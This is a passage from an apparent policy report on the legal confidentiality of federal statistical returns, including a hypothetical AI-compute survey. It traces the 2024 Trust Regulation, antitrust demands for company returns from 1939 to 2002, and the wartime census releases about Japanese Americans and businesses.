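A statistical agency usually sits inside a department with other duties, and often relies on that department's lawyers and computer staff. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) regulated that relationship in *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), which statisticians call the Trust Regulation. It took effect on December 10, 2024, and binds 16 recognized statistical agencies and units, including the Census Bureau and EIA, along with their parent departments.

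The rule implements functional separation by controlling access. Each statistical agency must keep "exclusive authority" to grant access to its confidential data and to the computer systems that hold them. The head of the department may not look at the data unless designated as an agent by the head of the statistical agency. The agency must log who opens the data and when. If someone accesses the data or systems without authorization, the agency and the department must notify OMB's chief statistician and report within 30 days on how they are fixing the problem.

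For a compute survey, this rule closes a gap in Title 13. Sworn BIS officers could not examine a Census Bureau return merely because they work for the Commerce Department; the head of the bureau would first have to authorize them. A Secretary of Energy might also claim, under CIPSEA's consent provision, to be the "head of the agency" who may approve a disclosure. The rule weakens that claim by requiring a department to delegate control over access to the head of its statistical agency unless a statute forbids it.

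The rule still seems to be in force. In late August 2026, NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* described its requirements as current law. Departments have had little outside scrutiny under it so far. Each department's inspector general must review compliance at least once every three years, but the first reviews cannot start before December 10, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). Statistical agencies have until the same date to revise any policies or structures that stop them from meeting their duties, MeriTalk reported.

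At least one department may not be moving toward compliance. The Commerce Department's order on noise is hard to reconcile with the rule, which requires a parent department to let its statistical agencies choose their own methods. On August 19 the department also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that it was "definitely troubling" to revise the department's policies without incorporating what the rule requires. These changes did not give anyone access to an individual company's records, but they suggest that the department does not feel tightly bound by the rule.

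The sanctions are mild. An inspector general reports to the department and to Congress, and the chief statistician posts recommendations online. OMB could also repeal the rule without a vote in Congress. Much therefore depends on whether the head of a statistical agency is willing to refuse a request and has the staff to monitor access. An acting head would probably find it harder to refuse a cabinet secretary. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 13 principal statistical agencies had permanent heads on July 1, 2026, and that EIA shrank from 371 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal year 2024 to 246 in 2026.

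### Six requests for one return

Suppose Dry Fork has answered the same questions twice, once for a Census Bureau survey under Title 13 and once for an EIA survey with a CIPSEA pledge. Six parties want its answers, and Dry Fork refuses to consent. The table shows whether each could get the agency's record and use it against the company.

| Who asks | Census Bureau's record (Title 13) | EIA's record (CIPSEA) |
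|---|---|---|
| BIS | No | No |
| FTC | No | No |
| Grand jury | Probably not, but unsettled | Probably not, but unsettled |
| Congressional committee | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Civil litigant | No, on the reasoning of *Baldrige* | Probably not, but *Baldrige* does not decide it |
| Public-records requester | No | No |

BIS and the FTC have the weakest claims, because they want the return for enforcement, which both statutes rule out. The public-records requester's claim also fails under both. *Baldrige* exempts the Census Bureau's record from such requests, and CIPSEA treats a release under the Freedom of Information Act as a nonstatistical use.

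The civil litigant might be a customer who says Dry Fork rented out more chips than it had. The Census Bureau can rely on the privilege the Court recognized in *Baldrige*, but EIA would have to persuade a judge that section 3572 creates one too. EIA has a good argument, since the section bars disclosing identifiable data for any nonstatistical use, and the definition of such uses includes adjudication. The customer could reply that courts read privileges strictly, and that CIPSEA's exemption from public-records requests does not settle whether the data can be obtained in a lawsuit.

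It is harder to say whether a grand jury, which hears evidence and decides whether to bring criminal charges, could obtain the data. The Census Bureau can argue that section 9 has no exception for grand juries, and that Burger concluded Congress intended it "to preclude all disclosure" of raw data. A prosecutor would answer that *Baldrige* was a civil case, and that the public has a stronger interest in evidence of a crime than in Denver's vacancy figures. The bureau seems to have the better argument, because Congress wrote the ban without weighing competing needs for the data. EIA can add that CIPSEA expressly lists law enforcement among nonstatistical purposes, but it has no Supreme Court precedent on its own statute.

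The committee's request is the most uncertain case. Section 9 makes no exception for committees, and under *Baldrige* the courts must follow the section until Congress changes it, which a single committee cannot do. But a committee would rely on Congress's constitutional power to investigate, and might argue that a statute addressed to Commerce Department officials does not limit that power. Section 3572 is similarly uncertain. Its companion section of findings describes the pledge as an assurance that nobody will use the data against a respondent "in any agency action", and a congressional hearing is not an agency action. Section 3572's operative clauses are broader and forbid disclosure for any nonstatistical use. Congress could settle the matter by passing a new law, which would prevail over either statute.

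All six could also ask Dry Fork for its file copies. The copy of the Census Bureau form is immune from legal process, so BIS, the FTC, the grand jury and the litigant cannot compel Dry Fork to hand it over. The same is true of the committee only if a congressional subpoena counts as legal process. Section 3572 gives the copy of the EIA form no such immunity. The public-records requester still gets nothing, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only the records of federal agencies, but each of the others could demand the copy under its existing powers. BIS could then get Dry Fork's answer of 30,000 from the company without anyone at EIA breaking the promise.

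## Antitrust investigators and company returns, 1939 to 2002

Several of the six hypothetical requests for Dry Fork's return resemble real ones. From 1939 to the early 1990s, antitrust investigators at the Justice Department and the FTC repeatedly sought information that companies had given statistical agencies in confidence. They mostly argued that existing law already entitled them to it, rather than asking Congress to abolish the promise of confidentiality. By the end of 1961, both the Interior Department and the Supreme Court had accepted this argument.

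### The exception in section 4(b)

The law that investigators relied on most began as an attempt to reduce paperwork. In the late 1930s Stuart Rice, who would soon head the statistical division of the Bureau of the Budget (the predecessor of OMB), wanted statistical agencies to share companies' answers instead of each asking for the same facts. When he proposed a law to allow this, enforcement officials, including those in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, asked why they could not have access to the answers too. Rice and his colleagues then drafted bills that would restrict sharing for "taxation, regulation, or investigation".

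Congress passed the Federal Reports Act on December 24, 1942, but section 4(b), which governed the transfer of confidential information, had no such restriction. It let one federal agency release a respondent's information to another if any one of four conditions held:

- The agency released only totals or summaries.
- The agency had not declared the information confidential when collecting it.
- The respondent consented.
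- The receiving agency had authority to collect the information itself, backed by criminal penalties for anyone who failed to supply it.

The statisticians thought the condition about compulsory powers covered two statistical agencies that could both require a company to answer. Sharing one answer would spare the company a second form. The budget director, Harold Smith, explained the bill in much the same way to Bruce Fleming, an executive at a heating equipment maker, who had written in November 1942 that many businessmen had grave doubts about how confidentially the government handled their reports. Section 4(a) offered some reassurance by subjecting the receiving agency's staff to the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as the staff who had collected the data. That would help keep a company's figures from its competitors, but it did not clearly stop the receiving agency from using them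 against the company.

The Justice Department read the condition about compulsory powers more broadly. A subpoena can order a company to produce documents, with a fine or imprisonment for refusing. The department argued that because it used subpoenas, it had authority to collect the information under threat of penalties, and could therefore take the same information from any agency that already held it. In 1945 it asked the Bureau of Mines and the War Production Board for individual oil companies' data, which it planned to give to the Antitrust Division.

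Clem Linnenberg, a member of Rice's staff, thought this reading was wrong. As Anderson and Seltzer recount, he replied that the department could at most recommend that a grand jury ask a court for a subpoena, and that a grand jury is an arm of the court, not part of the department. This was a fair point about the Justice Department, but it was weaker for the FTC, which could demand reports from companies in its own name. A broader objection to the Justice Department's reading is that, because many enforcement agencies can compel companies to produce records, a pledge of confidentiality would protect companies least from the officials they had most reason to fear. Under that reading, BIS could see Dry Fork's statistical file because it has the power to demand the company's invoices.

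Linnenberg was much less confident that anyone could prevent a transfer. He found nothing in the act that let the Budget Bureau forbid the Bureau of Mines from releasing the data, or order the Justice Department "to stop pestering" it. The Budget Bureau approved other agencies' forms, so it could threaten to withhold approval in future, but Linnenberg thought persuasion was better.

The census law specifically protected the Census Bureau's records, so it was in a stronger position than the Bureau of Mines, which had no comparable statute and relied on its own promise to companies. In late 1947, after the wartime power to release company returns had lapsed, the Federal Munitions Board asked for confidential returns from the census of manufactures. Officials agreed that the Census Bureau would first have to get a waiver from each company. In 1953 the FTC's chairman, Edward Howrey, complained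 that his agency had to collect the same facts again because of the bureau's secrecy, but a committee reviewing the bureau's programs concluded that it could not give the FTC the returns.

### The oil companies' files

The Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, collected oil statistics through a voluntary survey. The form asked whether the bureau could disclose the company's individual data. If the company ticked "no", the department promised to keep the data confidential, with an exception for disclosure to defense agencies but none for antitrust investigators.

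After Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, western Europe lost much of its oil supply, and the Eisenhower administration helped the large American oil companies redirect crude oil there. Gasoline prices in the United States rose sharply in January 1957. At a Senate hearing the next month, Assistant Secretary of the Interior Felix Wormser said he had no authority to act even if the price went up by 50 cents a gallon. Senator Estes Kefauver called this "the most outrageous statement I have ever heard". On February 14 the Secretary of the Interior, Fred Seaton, tried to repair the damage by promising to cooperate with the Justice Department's antitrust investigations of the industry.

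Five days later Attorney General Herbert Brownell took up the offer and asked for all of the Interior Department's petroleum files, including those of the Bureau of Mines, so that the FBI and Justice Department lawyers could inspect and copy them. A grand jury was due to meet in Alexandria, Virginia, on March 4. Marling Ankeny, the director of the Bureau of Mines, objected that his surveys relied on voluntary answers and would be in serious jeopardy if companies concluded that the promise did not apply to the Justice Department. The Interior Department supported him and refused the request.

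Brownell tried again on August 7 with a request that sounded more modest, though he still wanted access to every file. His staff would study the files and make a tentative selection, and the two departments would then discuss whether using those records was appropriate. Ankeny objected as strongly as before, but this time his superiors did not support him. On September 5, 1957, the acting secretary, Hatfield Chilson, told Brownell that the Interior Department "will be guided by your opinion" and that he had ordered the files opened.

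No court had ruled on section 4(b) in the meantime, and Congress had not amended it. Anderson and Seltzer find the reversal unsurprising because Brownell was Eisenhower's key adviser on domestic policy, while Ankeny ran a bureau inside another department. The outcome seems to have depended more on the two men's rank than on the merits of the legal argument.

In April 1958 the Justice Department went further and asked for copies of certain companies' survey returns for 1956 and 1957. Ankeny suggested that it subpoena the information from the companies instead. He also pointed out that a few large firms accounted for so much production that the statistics would be worthless if even one stopped answering. A survey of AI compute would have the same weakness. On May 29, while Ankeny was still trying to delay the release of the returns, the grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to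 raise and fix prices after the Suez crisis.

Raymond Bowman, who had succeeded Rice at the Budget Bureau, asked both departments in August to meet him before the Interior Department released anything. The meetings that fall did not settle the matter. On November 28 Peyton Stapp, a member of Bowman's staff, wrote to the bureau's deputy director, Elmer Staats. He conceded that it was too late to stop the transfer and that their legal authority to stop it was uncertain. Stapp also decided against a letter of protest. If the bureau told the Interior Department in writing not to proceed, it would have to enforce that, which it was not prepared to do. A milder letter would put the bureau's acquiescence on record. He planned to say informally that his office had no further objection, while making clear that it was unhappy.

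Stapp's office had assumed that only the Budget Bureau could order a release under section 4(b), and Stapp had thought it would do so only when the release would not harm the respondent. It now appeared that the agency holding the data could decide for itself. Stapp wanted to issue a policy that no agency should disclose statistical reports for use against respondents in law enforcement, regulation or taxation. Staats doubted that the Budget Bureau had the authority to do this and preferred a statement that would only discourage requests for such disclosures.

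Stapp also wanted to keep the affair quiet because he feared that respondents to every government survey might stop cooperating if they learned of it. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better," he wrote. He was probably right about the immediate effect of disclosure, but the secrecy left companies relying on a promise the government had already broken.

The secrecy also kept later statisticians from learning about the breach. Stapp wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which an agency had given law enforcers confidential data of this sort, although the Census Bureau had released business returns to other agencies a decade before, during the war. In 1975 Joseph Duncan, then in charge of statistical policy at OMB, told an audience of statisticians that he knew of no breach of a confidentiality pledge by federal statisticians.

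The government broke its promise to the companies but did not win a conviction. The companies had the trial moved to Tulsa, Oklahoma, where it opened on February 1, 1960. On February 12, after the prosecution rested, they asked the judge to acquit them, and he did so the next day. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the files affected the trial, so the acquittals are weak evidence of how useful the files were. The files may have been more useful during the grand jury's investigation.

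### *St. Regis* and the file copies

In the later 1950s the FTC was also looking for antitrust violations, and some of its staff asked Ed Goldfield, an assistant director of the Census Bureau, to show them a list of companies' returns from the census of manufactures. Goldfield refused and told them to check the law with their own lawyers, who agreed with him. He then suggested that they copy a blank census form, put the FTC's name on it and send it to the companies, since the FTC could compel them to answer.

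The FTC officials did not want answers obtained that way. Goldfield said they believed a company would have filled in the census form honestly because it was guaranteed confidentiality, but that answering the FTC would be like testifying against itself. They wanted to "walk into court and wave a copy of a census questionnaire". Goldfield told this story in a 1991 interview, more than thirty years later, and he was not a neutral witness, so the dialogue is probably not exact. If his account is broadly right, the FTC valued the forms because of the promise of confidentiality it wanted to get around. The first few forms might have been excellent evidence, but companies that learned the FTC had obtained them would have had reason to fill in later forms as cautiously as they answered the FTC.

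The FTC then turned to subpoenaing the copies that companies kept of their forms, instead of seeking the originals from the Census Bureau. The bureau sent companies an extra blank form and encouraged them to keep a copy of their answers, in case it had questions or they wanted to consult the copy for the next survey. Several companies went to court. In a case involving Beatrice Foods, a federal appeals court held in 1960 that the copies were confidential.

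The St. Regis Paper Company had been resisting the FTC's requests for documents since an investigation began in September 1956. In July 1959 the FTC declared it in default and began proceedings to fine it $100 a day. By April 1960 the company had supplied everything except the file copies of its 1958 census reports. An appeals court ordered it to hand those over too, which conflicted with another appeals court's decision in Beatrice Foods. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question.

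Federal agencies disagreed over *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*. The Commerce Department filed a brief against the FTC's position, which the Budget Bureau also opposed. The outcome depended on section 9 of Title 13, which then restricted what the Commerce Department could do with a return but did not mention the company's own copy.

In November 1961, Justice Tom Clark, a former attorney general who had also worked in the Antitrust Division, sent the other justices an eight-page memorandum. He spent seven pages on the company's obstruction and the question of fines, and discussed the census reports only on the last. He argued that section 9, read literally, did not make the copies confidential, and that courts should strictly interpret any law that suppresses evidence. He conceded that the result might be bad policy, but wrote that "Congress can amend the statute". Chief Justice Earl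 Warren was undecided about the copies but did not think the question very important. He wrote that the FTC could find the facts by other means, and that a company that wanted to thwart it could destroy its copies.

In December the Court ruled for the FTC by six votes to three. Clark's majority opinion held that Congress had restricted the use of census reports only while they were in the hands of the officials who received them. Companies that had followed the Census Bureau's advice to keep copies were therefore worse off than those that had kept none, because the FTC could demand the copies.

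In dissent, Justice Hugo Black pointed to the pledge printed on the forms that nobody would use the information "for purposes of taxation, investigation, or regulation". He wrote that the government should not use "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise" to let one of its arms do what it had promised none would do. Clark's reading of section 9 was stronger, since the section said nothing about copies, but Black described the promise as a company would have understood it. As with Taft's proclamation, the public promise was broader than the statute behind it, and the respondent bore the loss.

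The litigation had already worried the Census Bureau. In June 1961 its director, Richard Scammon, asked the Antitrust Division not to subpoena a file copy from a company in the banana business. He wrote that the court cases had made companies suspicious, and that some of the largest had stopped supplying reports for a few of the bureau's basic series. He added that the bureau relied on companies to answer promptly, before they had final audited figures and without asking their lawyers about the legal risks first. Scammon had every reason to stress the damage, but his letter identifies delay as a less obvious part of it. A company that expects a form to reach the FTC may still answer truthfully, but only months later, after its lawyers have reviewed every line.

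After the ruling, the Census Bureau and its supporters turned to Congress, which took up Clark's invitation. In the summer of 1962 a House committee heard dozens of witnesses, including trade associations, businessmen and statisticians who supported the bureau. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted to open the original returns to antitrust enforcers instead of closing off the copies. Congress rejected his argument and added the file-copy clause to section 9. President Kennedy signed the change into law on October 15, 1962.

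Congress restored the promise of confidentiality within a year because the dispute was public and the companies could lobby for a remedy. The companies in the Bureau of Mines case could not do the same, because the officials who wanted to protect them had also kept the breach quiet. The 1962 amendment covered only census reports and did not change section 4(b) of the Federal Reports Act, so other agencies' returns remained as exposed as the oil companies' had been.

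### From Shell Oil to CIPSEA

In the 1970s, Congress expanded the government's collection of energy data, and several of the new laws gave enforcers access to it. The Financial Reporting System, which Congress ordered in 1977, required a group of energy companies to report their finances in detail to EIA. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC helped design the form, partly so that it would collect information useful for antitrust work. EIA adopted many of their suggestions and rejected others.

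Eight of the 27 companies that received the form sued in March 1979, arguing that EIA had turned a tool for energy planning into one for antitrust enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware replied that Congress regarded competition as part of energy policy and had specifically ordered the collection of data on the industry's competitive structure. The court added that the companies had not identified any question that was useless for energy planning. If prosecutors later used a company's answers in a way that violated its rights, the court said, the company could object in that proceeding.

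The court also showed that the Federal Reports Act gave companies little protection. The test under section 4(b), by then renumbered, was whether the agency had declared the information confidential when collecting it, not whether the company considered it secret. EIA's criteria for releasing the answers had openly allowed sharing, with ten days' written notice to the company, so EIA had broken no pledge. For companies worried about prosecution, the result was much the same as in 1957, because an agency that had not promised to keep their answers from investigators could share them.

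The companies appealed, and on March 23, 1981, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Lewis Powell dissented. He wrote that EIA was compelling 27 companies to answer 7,200 requests for information, and that antitrust enforcers might obtain facts through them that legal safeguards would bar them from getting directly. He feared that the Energy Department's powers would become "a blanket discovery authority" for the Justice Department and the FTC. Powell thought the question serious enough for the Court to hear, but he did not conclude that the sharing was unlawful. Because the Court declined the case, the justices did not decide what Congress had intended.

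About a decade later, EIA did try to keep company data from prosecutors. The Justice Department was investigating possible price-fixing after oil prices rose during a heating-oil shortage in December 1989 and again during the Persian Gulf crisis. It asked EIA for individual companies' data, but EIA refused because it believed a statistical agency should not supply such data for law enforcement. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the Justice Department at first closed its investigation without the data but then reopened the matter.

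The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the rest of the executive branch, decided whether the department's Antitrust Division could have the records it wanted. The office issued its opinion to the Energy Department and the Antitrust Division on March 20, 1991. Its *Best Effort List of Legal Advice Documents* identifies the opinion as "Release of Trade Secret Act Information Under the Federal Energy Administration Act".

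The opinion is obscure, although it is important to energy companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The OLC's Opinions*, a database of opinions that the office has published or released in litigation, has no entry between March 4 and April 29, 1991. The Energy Information Administration's *Confidentiality of Information on EIA Electric Power Surveys*, which explains a policy that took effect in November 2001, describes the opinion's conclusion. Under the opinion's reading of the Federal Energy Administration Act, EIA had to hand over individual companies' data whenever the Justice Department or another federal agency asked for them for official use, which could include enforcing federal law.

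The likely basis is section 12 of that act, which the Delaware court had quoted in 1979. The section mainly concerns oversight by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. It bars the Comptroller General from making trade secrets public, but requires the Comptroller General "or the Administrator" to disclose them to other federal departments "for official use upon request". EIA had inherited the Administrator's information duties. EIA could have argued that Congress did not intend a provision about audits to give prosecutors access to every company return, but the wording is mandatory and does not exclude law enforcement.

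This rule was harsher than the one the companies had fought in *Shell Oil*. EIA's earlier guidelines required the requesting agency to state that it needed the data for its lawful duties, but under the 1991 opinion, as EIA described it, a request for official use was enough. Section 4(b) had at least allowed the collecting agency to refuse, though the Interior Department was unwilling to keep refusing.

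Other laws protected companies less than they might have expected. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information, including "confidential statistical data", unless the law authorizes it. In 1958 Stapp had presumed that this act protected respondents. But in *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information*, Treanor (1999), an official in the Office of Legal Counsel, advised a mortgage regulator that the act did not prevent it from sharing companies' data with other financial regulators. Treanor also cited the office's earlier opinion that, more broadly, federal agencies are presumed free to exchange commercial regulatory information for legitimate government purposes unless a statute explicitly forbids it.

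The mortgage opinion concerned a regulator's data, and a statistical agency could have argued that its own records were different. But the opinion shows that if Congress wanted a reliable barrier, it would need to explicitly bar one agency from giving data to another. The government's lawyers would look for that explicit bar, so general confidentiality language was unlikely to be enough.

CIPSEA added that explicit bar in 2002. Unlike section 4(b), it has no exception for an agency with its own compulsory powers. It also expressly overrides section 12 of the Federal Energy Administration Act for data that EIA collects under a pledge of confidentiality. According to Anderson and Seltzer, EIA's website still gave the 1991 opinion as policy until 2005.

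The 1991 opinion still applied to data collected without a confidentiality pledge, which probably explains why EIA was still printing a warning to coal traders on Form EIA-8A in 2017. Anderson and Seltzer also doubt that officials could withstand a sustained attack on CIPSEA if a powerful attorney general wanted the data for an important enough reason.

CIPSEA also has no provision on the copies of reports that companies keep in their own files, and neither did section 9 before 1962. Under Clark's reasoning, a regulator with subpoena power could therefore demand those copies, as the FTC did from St. Regis.

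## The wartime release of census information, 1942 to 1947

Antitrust investigators had to argue that existing law entitled them to companies' returns, but during the Second World War Congress changed the law. From March 1942 to March 1947, the Secretary of Commerce could give any census record, about a person or a company, to any federal agency whose head asked for it in writing for use in the war. Most of the requests that historians have found were for business records, but the best-known releases concerned Japanese Americans, whom the Army removed from the West Coast to inland camps in 1942.

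### How Congress set the guarantee aside

The FBI was the first to push for access. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained that the Census Bureau had flatly refused many requests for information about people under investigation, including one in a case involving a Japanese American. In late 1939, soon after war broke out in Europe, the Justice Department drafted an amendment to open individual census reports to the FBI and to Army and Navy intelligence. *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 reply to an article by the bureau's deputy director, quotes the draft, which covered espionage and "other matters relating to the national defense". It required only that the Attorney General, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy believe that access served the public welfare.

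William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition to the amendment. Opponents argued that it would make people less willing to answer the 1940 census and would be unwise in a presidential election year. President Roosevelt agreed early in 1940 not to send it to Congress. Neither argument applied after the census and the election, and in early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire.

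His successor, J. C. Capt, had worked for the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs agency, and then handled patronage appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of his confirmation, Capt revived the proposal in a milder form. His bill allowed the use of individual census reports for "the national defense program", under rules that the Secretary of Commerce would write and the President would approve. Anyone who broke the rules would face a fine of up to $500, six months in jail, or both. The Senate passed the bill in August 1941. The House Census Committee was suspicious of it and had not approved it when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

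Four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Census Director J. C. Capt reminded Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones that the law still required the bureau to keep census answers confidential, and proposed an executive order to get around it. That failed, and the budget director refused to include a repeal of the confidentiality rule in the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill. Capt then arranged for Jones to send the repeal to the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment, which the committee approved within two days. The *New York Times* reported that agencies particularly wanted the answers of Japanese residents, to help in "mopping up those who had eluded the general evacuation orders". At a hearing on March 13, 1942, Senator Warren Austin of Vermont said that the Army could check its list of evacuees against names and addresses from the census. The act became law on March 27.

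The amendment became section 1402. It applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrode the 1929 confidentiality rule without repealing it. It covered any record "now or hereafter" in the Commerce Department's possession, including answers that people and companies had already given under a pledge of confidentiality. To get a record, the head of an agency had to request it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war", and the Secretary of Commerce could agree or refuse. The agency didn't need a court order or evidence against anyone. A similar clause today could let BIS see Dry Fork's answer of 30,000 chips, even if the company had given it years earlier.

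Roosevelt issued the regulations on May 9 as Executive Order 9157. They prescribed the form of a request and arranged for agencies to repay the Commerce Department's costs. An agency that wanted information "of a statistical character" also had to send a copy of its request to Stuart Rice's statistical division at the Budget Bureau. These were the least worrying requests, and an agency that wanted names for an investigation did not have to notify Rice.

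Anderson and Seltzer emphasize that the Roosevelt administration, and the Census Bureau's own leadership in particular, started the repeal. Austin had successfully resisted the FBI's proposal, but his successor, Capt, lobbied for much the same thing. This shows that a statistical agency's independence gives little protection if the government can replace its head. If Austin had stayed, the House might have held out longer, though probably not for long after Pearl Harbor.

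### Tables of where people lived

The bureau was helping the military locate Japanese Americans before section 1402 became law. In January 1942, its advisory committee discussed releasing figures on Japanese Americans to military intelligence by census tract, an area about the size of a neighborhood. Early that year Calvert Dedrick, a senior bureau statistician, went to California to help the war agencies. He obtained a duplicate set of the punch cards for Japanese Americans. Each card held one person's answers, and machines could sort and count the cards quickly. Tables made from the cards showed how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in areas as small as a city block. The bureau published nearly all of this material, but not until 1943, after the removals.

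On March 21, six days before the act became law, Capt sent Dedrick a telegram telling him to use any available information as the war effort required, "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". Capt added that public recognition of the bureau's work was important. The telegram shows that Dedrick was following the director's policy, although some accounts, including Anderson and Seltzer's own early work, concentrated on Dedrick.

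The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the bureau released the tables legally under the Second War Powers Act. The act can't be the legal basis for any tables supplied before March 27, which had to comply with the 1929 law. They probably did, because a count of the Japanese residents on a block normally identifies nobody, and Dedrick, as a census employee, could examine individual reports. In *Discussion*, another response to the deputy director's article, the statistician Fienberg accepted that there was no evidence of a direct violation. But he found "concerted efforts to get around the confidentiality restrictions" and judged the bureau's conduct unethical by today's standards.

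There is a reasonable argument that the bureau's tables broke the law's rules on purpose and detriment, because locating people in order to remove them is hard to describe as a statistical purpose and was plainly to their detriment. The bureau's best defense is that those rules protected only individual answers, and that a table is a statistical product however the reader uses it. On that reading, which fits how officials then understood the law, the bureau had to keep each family's form secret but could tell the Army which blocks to search. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, described the tables in much the same way in LAist's *Yes the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. He said they "revealed no one's individual identity" but showed where the Army was most likely to find Japanese Americans.

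Some officials doubted at the time that the removals were necessary. Hoover, who had wanted census records on individual suspects, argued that nobody had shown that security required removing everyone. In the 1980s a federal commission concluded that military necessity had not justified the removals.

Anderson and Seltzer use the term "meso data" for tables that cover areas small enough for officials to find and target a vulnerable group. They distinguish these tables from both national or regional totals and individual records, and argue that statistical agencies have a special duty to prevent such targeting. An investigator might similarly use a table of AI chips by electrical substation to work out which building to visit, even if the table didn't name the owner. Modern rules against identifying a respondent would block many such tables, since few places have several large data centers.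 The rules would do less to protect a cluster of similar companies, just as the 1929 law did little for a neighborhood of Japanese American families.

### The list of 79 names

On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the Commerce Department for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, wanted them for an investigation of threats to the President. The Census Bureau supplied them within seven days. The Los Angeles Times article *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007) reported that the list had 79 names. The list also gave each person's address, age, sex, citizenship status and occupation.

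The stated reason for the request was weak. In March 1942, on a train from Los Angeles to the Manzanar camp in California, Juichi Uyemoto reportedly told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt. The remark later came up in congressional hearings. By the time Morgenthau wrote, 17 months had passed and Uyemoto was in a mental hospital with schizophrenia. The Secret Service had an obvious interest in threats to a president who lived in Washington, but the published accounts show no link, other than ancestry, between the 79 people and Uyemoto or any other threat.

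Section 1402 made the release legal, though the 1929 law would have prohibited it. Because of that change, the list matters to the bureau's reputation even though it is short. People had answered the 1940 census under a pledge of confidentiality, and three years later the government used their answers to identify potential suspects by ancestry.

Seltzer thought the bureau's speed pointed to a "well-established path" (Scientific American's *Confirmed*, 2007) and that there may have been earlier releases of the same kind. This is plausible, but the bureau's practice with requests for business records could also explain the speed. By August 1943 it had been handling those requests for a year, some of them within days. The Washington list was also short, and the request for it came from a cabinet secretary who cited the President's safety.

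Anderson and Seltzer also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, none of which concerned Japanese Americans. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, reported that the bureau gave the FBI information about other people counted in the 1940 census. It is still unclear whether the Secret Service put anyone on the Washington list under surveillance.

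### Company records

The record is fuller for businesses. Anderson and Seltzer used the Commerce Department's files to document nine requests for business data between August 1942 and November 1945. The requesting agencies were mostly economic, including the Departments of Agriculture and Labor, the Treasury, and wartime bodies such as the War Production Board, which directed industrial production. Five requests were for lists of names and addresses. The rest were for more detailed information, usually the output of individual plants.

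Some of these uses were harmless. The Treasury wanted the addresses of department stores, hat shops and other retailers to send them posters advertising war bonds. The Labor Department wanted a list of every manufacturing establishment in 1939 for the work of its Bureau of Labor Statistics, much the kind of sharing Rice had always favored. But Anderson and Seltzer could not give a purpose for seven of the nine episodes. In one of those seven, the Office of Price Administration, which enforced price controls, asked for mailing lists from the 1939 retail census. The purpose may have been statistical, since the reply went to the head of the agency's statistical standards office.

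The Commerce Department sometimes acted on requests before the paperwork was complete. When the head of the Treasury's war savings staff asked for the retailers' addresses in February 1943, the department replied that the law required a request from the Secretary of the Treasury himself, but that it was already preparing and forwarding the lists "to avoid delays". Secretary Morgenthau's letter arrived almost three weeks later. In August 1942 the department had likewise sent the War Production Board's first documented request to Capt "for appropriate action" three days before it formally agreed. Releasing addresses early for war bond posters harmed nobody, but officials treated the written request from an agency head, one of the few safeguards in section 1402, as a formality.

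The count of nine episodes is certainly too low. On August 14, 1942, Rice wrote to remind three agencies that they had to send him copies of their requests for confidential statistical information. He listed 26 requests from the War Production Board, four from the Office of Price Administration and one from the Tariff Commission. That makes at least 31 in the 96 days since Roosevelt had signed the executive order, or about one every three days. Anderson and Seltzer calculate that the same rate over five years would have produced about 600 requests for business data alone. The pace may have slowed after 1942, the year the government was converting the economy to war production. But agencies later often went straight to census officials, and the Commerce Department's files may hold no record of those requests.

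The Commerce Department granted eight of the nine documented requests as asked. The exception came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, which wanted data on the production of superphosphate, a fertilizer. A business association had privately collected a substantial part of the data. The department was willing to release what companies had told the Census Bureau under a pledge of confidentiality, but it worried that the industry would criticize the bureau for passing on the association's figures. The Authority withdrew its request.

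The releases continued for a time after the war ended. In November 1945, nearly three months after Japan surrendered, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace proposed arrangements to keep supplying census information to the Civilian Production Administration, which had replaced the War Production Board. The statute tied each release to "the conduct of the war", but officials evidently interpreted that phrase generously.

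Businesses generally seem to have accepted the wartime sharing. They had some reason to, because most of the nine known requests were for planning, buying supplies or compiling statistics, and none was plainly for prosecution. Their acceptance is weak evidence that companies would tolerate sharing with enforcers, partly because many probably did not know when an agency had received their returns. When the Commerce Department sent mailing lists to the Agriculture Department in 1943, it asked that department to keep them strictly confidential and not publish them, but it did not limit the government's own use of them.

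Section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947, and the 1929 law again governed the bureau's records. Anderson and Seltzer did not trace how the agencies that had already received company data used it or whether they kept it. Some officials had to relearn the old rule. In July 1948 the tax authorities asked the bureau for a return from the Zigler Canning Company, and the bureau proposed requiring the company's consent, as it had with the Munitions Board. Before signing the reply, Charles Sawyer, Secretary of Commerce for two months, asked his lawyers whether the ban really applied to the heads of other departments, and whether it was "good government practice".

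### How the releases came to light

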